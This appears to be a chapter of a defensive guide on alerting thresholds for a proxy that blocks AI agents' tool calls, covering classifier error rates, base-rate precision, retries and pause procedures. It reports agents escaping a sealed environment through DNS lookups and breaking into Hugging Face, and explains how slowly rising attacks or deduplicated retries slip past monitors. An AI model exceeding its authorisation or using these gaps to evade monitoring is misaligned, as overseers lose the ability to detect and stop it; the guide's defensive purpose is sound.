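A rule also needs a responder who can tell a dangerous call from a harmless one. The best evidence on how well people do this is discouraging. In a study, Anthropic slipped one dangerous command into each of 1,053 testers' coding sessions. The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers were working in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

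Putting a person behind auto mode's classifier would have stopped barely more commands than the classifier alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, while auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands.

There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to a security team. The testers had no stake in the code and were busy with another task, while a responder on call knows from the alert that something is unusual and looks at little else for the next few minutes. The study also tested only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic makes the classifier that performed best. The commands were also obviously dangerous, and the same classifier did much worse on the vague requests in Ji and colleagues' benchmark.

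Anthropic's figures from real use point the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and a model graded the harm.

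The shop's responders should get few alerts, each with the user's request and the blocked calls attached, because they would probably treat noisy alerts the way people treat frequent permission prompts. The testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew. People who get too many prompts also find ways to avoid them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands.

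An alert should describe what was blocked without calling it an attack. "The proxy blocked 52 of this agent's calls" is a better message than "Attack detected", since a responder who has seen several false alarms may stop believing the next one. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a service that can stop a customer's agent mid-conversation, similarly warns that a flag means the agent's actions need review and doesn't establish that anyone broke a rule.

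### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In June, OpenAI's responders traced a network scan to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue. Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's August report set out a stricter procedure. OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they are expected to pause the activity.

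This makes doubt a reason to stop, but the June mistake could still happen. A responder could dismiss a scan during a hacking test as a false alarm, or the monitor could rate the scan too low to page anyone.

The new arrangements were tested in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for its frontier models. OpenAI says the model got out through DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into an address. Software makes these lookups all the time, so the breach might well not have shown up in a count of blocked calls.

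The shop can apply the same principle on a smaller scale. When a severe alert fires, the proxy holds refunds and outgoing email in that session until a person has shown that the alert was false. The customer may wait half an hour for a refund, but nobody else is affected. The shop should pause the whole refund agent only if an attack has spread to many sessions.

Such a hold also covers the case where nobody answers the page. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if its responders don't reply in time, and in November it introduced Control Room, a system that can carry out the stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After a monitor or a person triggers a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds.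 The delay comes from a cache, which the software uses to avoid checking every request.

Thirty-five seconds is fast compared with any human response, but an agent that makes 12 forbidden calls a minute would make seven more in that time. The shop's proxy can act sooner because it already checks every call, so it can refuse the next refund as soon as the hold is in place. Control Room also fails closed, so if it goes down, every research job stops. The shop would have to decide whether its customers could tolerate a similar stoppage.

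## Where to set the threshold

The 5% limit and the minimum of 20 blocks in the shop's alert rule are still placeholders. To replace them, the shop has to decide how readily the proxy should block a call and how many blocks should raise an alert. Each decision needs its own evidence, but changing how readily the proxy blocks calls usually means resetting the alert threshold too.

### How readily the proxy should block

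Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, gives a one-word verdict on each action. If it flags an action, the classifier reviews the same material using step-by-step reasoning and can overturn the block. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026. An action is "overeager" if the agent went further than its user had authorised.

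| | False blocks, in 10,000 real calls | Misses, in 52 real overeager actions | Misses, in 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also overturns some correct ones. It can't offset these by catching actions the filter missed, because it reviews only the actions that the filter blocks. Using the filter alone would catch about ten more of every 100 overeager actions, but that is a small gain for the number of false blocks it would add. The shop would have 8,500 false blocks a day instead of 400, and 99% of harmless sessions would contain at least one.

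The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30% (a 95% confidence interval). The filter's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over several runs. Anthropic also tuned the filter on this set, which probably makes its result look better than it would on new actions. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. An operator would need around 220 dangerous actions to measure a miss rate of about 17% to within five percentage points. The false-block rate is more certain, since 40 blocks in 10,000 calls gives a range of 0.3% to 0.5%.

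In August, a later version of the classifier missed 11% (range 9% to 13%) of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study with testers. Apollo's tests also found fewer misses after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. But Anthropic didn't publish a new false-block rate with either result, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from stricter blocking.

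OpenAI has published refusal and miss rates for the reviewer in Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused 0.9% of a sample of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. Users approve almost everything, so some of those refusals may have been correct. The reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections. The 0.7% figure covers attempts to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload files. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises it to 9.8%, mainly because the reviewer rated those cases as not serious enough to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed. A miss rate therefore depends partly on what the testers count as dangerous.

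The right threshold also depends on the stakes. Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code the same vague requests in low-impact settings, such as a development queue, and in high-impact ones, such as a production queue. The classifier was stricter in the high-impact settings, where it blocked 35% of acceptable actions, compared with 9% in the low-impact ones. The miss rate for all actions was still 75% in the high-impact settings, compared with 88% in the low-impact ones. Many of the misses were file edits, which the classifier never reviews, however strict it is.

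### Better evidence can reduce both errors

When every setting gives unacceptable results, the proxy may need more information. *Shall We Approve?* describes Caper, a system that runs each shell command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows a model what the command changed, and keeps or undoes the changes. Its test has 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary-looking command starts a program that destroys a file. Each is paired with a harmless task that has the same request and command but a safe program, so blocking the command in the harmless task counts as a false block.

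| What the approving model sees | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Seeing more of the conversation made the model more suspicious of dangerous and harmless commands alike, and it could tell them apart only when it saw their observed effects. The benchmark favours Caper because it was designed so that the command's text doesn't show the harm. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the evidence.

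The shop can't try out a refund and then undo it, but its proxy could get similar evidence from the warehouse's records.

### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

The second setting, the number of blocks that raises an alert, depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Call the share of hijacked sessions that raise an alert the detection rate, and the share of harmless sessions that raise one the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives the precision:

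```
                       base rate × detection rate
precision = ------------------------------------------------------------
            base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate
```

The best-known application of base-rate reasoning to computer security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The version published in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a small installation that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion affects about ten records, so the day's records amount to 100,000 ten-record events, two of which are intrusions. Even if the detector catches both, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms, and only 2% of alarms are real. For 66% of alarms to be real, the false-alarm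 rate has to be one in 100,000.

Raising the detection rate barely improves precision. At one false alarm per 100,000 events, a detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of 66%, and one that catches 70% still has 58%. Axelsson concludes that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its false alarm rate. The argument also depends on an assumption about how people respond to false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

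The shop can run the same calculation on sessions. Its base rate is two hijacked sessions in 2,000, or 0.1%. Suppose each harmless session has 50 calls, the proxy falsely blocks 0.4% of those calls, and the blocks are independent. The detection rates below are guesses that the shop would have to replace with test results.

| Alert when a session has | False alarms a day | Hijacked sessions detected (assumed) | Precision |
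|---|---|---|---|
| Any block | 363 | 80% | 0.4% |
| Two or more | 34 | 65% | 4% |
| Three or more | 2.2 | 50% | 31% |
| Four or more | 0.1 | 40% | 89% |

Raising the alert threshold from one blocked request to three cuts false alarms by more than 99%, but misses three-eighths of the attacks that the lower threshold detects. A threshold of four gives the best precision but misses more than half of the hijacked sessions.

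These numbers apply to only one setting of the proxy. If the shop used a classifier with the 8.5% false-block rate of Anthropic's fast filter, 81% of harmless sessions would contain three or more blocks, and the same alert would produce about 1,600 false alarms a day.

Low base rates also reduce the precision of more sophisticated detectors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector that scored 0.879 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When 2% of sessions were attacks and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, its precision was 7.6%. At the shop's base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%, no better than alerting on any block.

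Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless examples chosen because they are difficult to classify. With attacks still at 2%, its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to the shop unless the vendor also describes the harmless sessions in the test.

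### What retries do to the calculation

The figure of 2.2 false alarms a day is right only if false blocks are independent, and they aren't when agents retry. If each false block gives the next call a 25% chance of being blocked too, about 35 harmless sessions a day reach three blocks. At 50%, about 104 do, and precision drops to 1%, from 31% with independent blocks. If the shop's measured 400 false blocks a day already include the retries, the same 50% chance brings about 50 harmless sessions to three blocks, and precision is 2%.

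How strongly blocks cluster varies from system to system. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests, the 68 airline runs with a block contained 93 blocks, compared with about 72 if blocks had been scattered at random. The 131 such retail runs contained 153, compared with about 138 by chance. This clustering is much weaker than in the 50% example. At the other extreme, the smallest model in Sankar and colleagues' tests averaged 1.9 attempts per blocked action when it got no reason for the block.

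Clustering also reduces the number of sessions with at least one flag, for the same total number of flags. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe that reads a model's internal activity for signs that an agent is about to leak information. The probe flagged 5% of calls. If those flags had been spread at random, about 69% of sessions would have had at least one, but 59% did. A rule that alerts on any block can therefore perform better than a calculation that assumes independent blocks suggests, while a rule that requires three blocks performs worse.

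Counting distinct blocked actions brings false alarms back down to about two a day, if each burst of retries concerns the same action. But hijacked agents retry too. In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payment agents that has no harmless tasks, 4,960 test runs produced 9,385 refused calls, or 1.9 per run, at the level where the policy refused every transfer. If the shop ignores repeats, a hijacked agent that keeps requesting one forbidden refund will never reach three distinct blocks, so the shop may detect fewer than half of attacks. It could add a second, higher limit on total blocks to catch such an agent.

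### Weighing a false alarm against a missed attack

The threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does as well as on precision, because a missed attack usually does much more harm than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a session is hijacked, given what the shop has seen. The expected harm is p times the harm of a missed attack if the shop ignores the session, and (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm if it raises an alert. The shop should alert when the first is larger.

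The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio, the same quantity that the sequential test updates. The odds of a hijacking, p ÷ (1 − p), equal the odds before any evidence multiplied by this ratio. So the rule becomes:

```
alert when   likelihood ratio  >  cost of a false alarm     1 − base rate
                                  ----------------------  ×  -------------
                                  cost of a missed attack     base rate
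```

With a base rate of 0.1%, the last fraction is 999. The shop's assumed figures, still with independent false blocks, give these likelihood ratios:

| Blocks in the session | Harmless sessions a day | Hijacked sessions a day | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,635 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| One | 328 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Two | 32 | 0.3 | 9 |
| Three | 2.1 | 0.2 | 96 |
| Four or more | 0.1 | 0.8 | About 7,900 |

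A session with exactly one block is slightly less likely to be hijacked than an average session. Hijacked sessions have more blocks on average, but under these assumptions most of them have either several or none.

Suppose a false alarm takes five minutes of an investigator's time, worth $5. If an attack costs the shop one $450 refund, the ratio has to exceed 5 ÷ 450 × 999, or about 11, so the shop should alert at three blocks. If the loss is $1,000, the ratio has to exceed 5, and two blocks are enough. If an attacker steals a customer list and the shop loses $10,000, the ratio has to exceed only 0.5, and even one block is enough to justify investigating. The shop could set a lower threshold for agents that can export customer data than for agents that can only issue small refunds. It should also set a higher threshold at night, when a false alarm wakes somebody up.

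The rule assumes that the investigator recognises every attack and stops it in time. If the investigator would prevent only half of the losses, the shop should halve the cost of a missed attack in the formula, which doubles the required ratio. An error in the base rate also changes the required ratio. If one session is hijacked every ten days instead of two a day, the required ratio is 20 times as high.

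### When there are too few people to review the alerts

Under the cost rule, a potential loss of $10,000 means the shop should investigate all of the roughly 364 sessions with a block. That would take 30 hours a day. If the shop has one person with two hours a day to spare, it can review only 24 sessions.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that in practice operators choose thresholds based on how many false alarms they have the capacity to review, not on a target for precision. An operator can set such a threshold from harmless traffic alone, which helps the shop because it has thousands of harmless sessions to measure and hardly any attacks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) defines the goal as detecting as many attacks as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below a limit.

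A threshold based on the number of blocks can't be finely adjusted. An alert at two blocks sends the reviewer about 36 sessions a day, which is too many to read in two hours. An alert at three blocks sends only about three sessions, which leaves most of that time unused. The shop can instead rank sessions by number of blocks, so that the reviewer first reads every session with three or more, then as many of those with two as time allows, which is about 21 of 33.

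Comparing the two thresholds also shows what more staff would be worth. Reviewing the sessions with exactly one block would cost the shop about $1,640 a day and find 0.3 attacks a day, worth $3,000 in total. That would be a good investment if reviewers stayed attentive, but they would read more than 1,000 harmless sessions for every real attack. Few people would still be reading carefully by then, so a model is better suited to reviewing these sessions.

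An overall limit on false alerts can hide a high rate for one agent. If 1% of all harmless sessions raise an alert, nearly all of those alerts might come from the refund agent, and its reviewer would stop trusting them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* suggests limiting the false-alert rate of the group where it is highest, or setting a separate limit for each group, but notes that some groups may have too little data to set one.

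Waiting for more evidence is another way to save effort. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. For the shop, waiting is reasonable only while the proxy holds refunds and outgoing email, because otherwise the attack may be over before the third block.

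### Fixed limits and learned baselines

The thresholds so far apply to single sessions. For an agent's total over an hour, the shop needs to know what is normal. With ten equally busy agents, each has about 1.67 false blocks an hour. The Poisson distribution describes how often independent events with a known average produce any given count:

```
P(k blocks) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!      where m is the average
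```

With m at 1.67, an agent should have eight or more blocks in about one of every 2,900 hours. Ten agents would then produce one false alarm every 12 days, so a limit of eight looks sensible.

A limit of eight is too low if agents retry blocked requests. If the average stays at 1.67 blocks an hour but each block has a 50% chance of leading to another, blocks arrive in bursts, and an agent has eight or more in 2.7% of hours. The shop would get six or seven false alarms a day instead of one every 12 days. It would have to raise the limit to 17 to get back to roughly the original rate. The placeholder minimum of 20 therefore looks reasonable, since some agent would reach it by chance only about once every two months.

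The shop can check for this problem by comparing the variance of its hourly counts with their average, since the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. In the example with retries, the variance is 5, three times the average. If the shop finds a similar gap, it should base its limit on past hours instead of the formula, or count sessions with a block. It should also multiply the block rate by each hour's number of calls, because a limit based on the daily average will be too low at midday and too high at night.

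A learned baseline adjusts itself. A common kind is a moving average that gives recent days more weight. For example, each day's new average could be 90% of the old average plus 10% of that day's count, and an alert could fire when a day's blocks exceed 1.5 times the average. If the shop adds agents and its normal count gradually rises from 400 to 600, nobody has to change the rule.

The same property lets an attack become normal. Suppose a campaign of attacks doubles the daily count to 800 and keeps it there. The alert fires for four days, then stops on the fifth because the average has risen to 538 and 800 is less than 1.5 times that. An attacker who increases blocks gradually may never trigger it. If blocks grow by 4% a day, each day's count is at most 1.4 times the average, yet after two months the shop has more than 4,000 blocks a day. Axelsson lists this among the weaknesses of self-learning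 detectors, which an attacker can train to treat an attack as normal.

Faults also inflate the baseline. One day with 1,000 blocks from a broken rule raises the average from 400 to 460, which makes the alert slightly less sensitive for the next week or so.

The shop can limit the damage by keeping a fixed ceiling above the learned limit, and by leaving a day out of the average until someone has explained its alerts. It can also compare the current average with the one from three months ago, which would expose the slow increase. For single sessions, a fixed limit seems better, because a session is too short to have its own history and an attacker can't gradually raise a fixed limit.

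### Tuning the thresholds on real traffic

Before changing a threshold, a company should check whether its false blocks have a simpler cause. Claude Code's classifier initially trusts only the working folder and the code repositories linked to it. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, adding the company's own code hosting and main internal services resolves the most common false blocks. But configuration edits can also remove protections. If an administrator replaces the list of absolute prohibitions and leaves out the entry that keeps the defaults, Claude Code discards its built-in rule against sending data out. The number of blocks would then fall, and the loss of the rule could be mistaken for an improvement.

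The shop can then run the new rule or classifier in log-only mode for a few weeks. On AWS, it should turn on log-only mode for the single rule, because doing so for the whole set stops every rule from blocking. AWS counts the decisions the rule would change, and treats a count that stays at zero as the sign that the rule won't block current traffic. If the count is zero after 100,000 calls, the rate of changed decisions is below about three in 100,000 with 95% confidence, provided that the calls are independent and future traffic is similar.

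For a classifier, AWS suggests starting with a threshold such as 0.7 and collecting the scores the classifier gives to real requests. AWS says the score metric covers requests that match the rule, so an operator who wants to see low scores may have to start with a lower threshold.

Log-only mode can't show how agents will react to a block, because the call goes through and the agent has no reason to retry. Once the shop enforces the rule, it may see considerably more blocks than it expected from the trial, and more sessions with three or more blocks. The alert threshold therefore needs its own trial after enforcement begins, with alerts going to a file for two weeks before they go to a person.

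Next, people have to label examples. With a random sample of 200 blocks, the shop can estimate the share that are false to within about seven percentage points. The labels should distinguish false blocks from correct blocks of harmless agents, such as a block on a refund request that came before the identity check. A second person should label some of the same cases. In Ji and colleagues' study, a person rechecked 50 labels that a model had assigned and agreed with 44 of them. The disagreements concerned unclear cases.

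Allowed calls also need labels, because they include the harmful calls that should have been blocked. These are hard to find by random sampling alone. If one allowed call in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 has only a 5% chance of including one. AWS recommends sampling from high, low and middling scores when an operator has no labelled data. The shop can also sample refunds and outgoing email more heavily, then weight the results to correct for it. If it reads 200 of 2,000 refunds, each harmful one it finds counts as ten.

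The shop can now replay past traffic through each candidate threshold, without running the calls, and count the alerts per day. It should choose the threshold on one month's sessions and check it on another's. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, a per-session threshold set on the sessions used to train the probe didn't carry over to new ones. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, one detector's threshold was meant to catch 80% of attacks but caught 68% in the test.

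With those counts, the shop can choose the lowest threshold that passes the cost rule and keeps reviews within the reviewer's two hours. The shop still needs the detection rate, but past traffic contains too few attacks to measure it. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases for the same reason.

To measure its detection rate, the shop can stage attacks on a copy of its system, with invented customers and a payment tool that moves no money. If ten of 20 staged sessions reach three blocks, the measured rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 70%. With 2.2 false alarms a day, precision would be between about 22% and 39%. The test should include some attacks that were not used to write the rules, and staff should keep all the staged attacks out of the learned baseline.

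Any change to the rules, the agent's model or the classifier can make the existing limits unreliable. Before version 2.1.211 of Claude Code, for example, the classifier allowed an agent to send code only to certain branches of a project. It now allows most others too, so an agent that behaves as before may be blocked less often. After such a change, the shop should replay a saved set of labelled calls and repeat the staged attacks before it relies on the old limits.

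Between changes, OpenAI monitors how often Codex asks to leave its sandbox, how often the reviewer refuses, how much delay it adds, how often users override it and which commands it flags most. Overrides are especially useful to the shop. If staff start approving most of what one rule blocks, either the rule is wrong or staff have stopped reading the requests before approving them. Checking a sample of 50 of those calls should show which.
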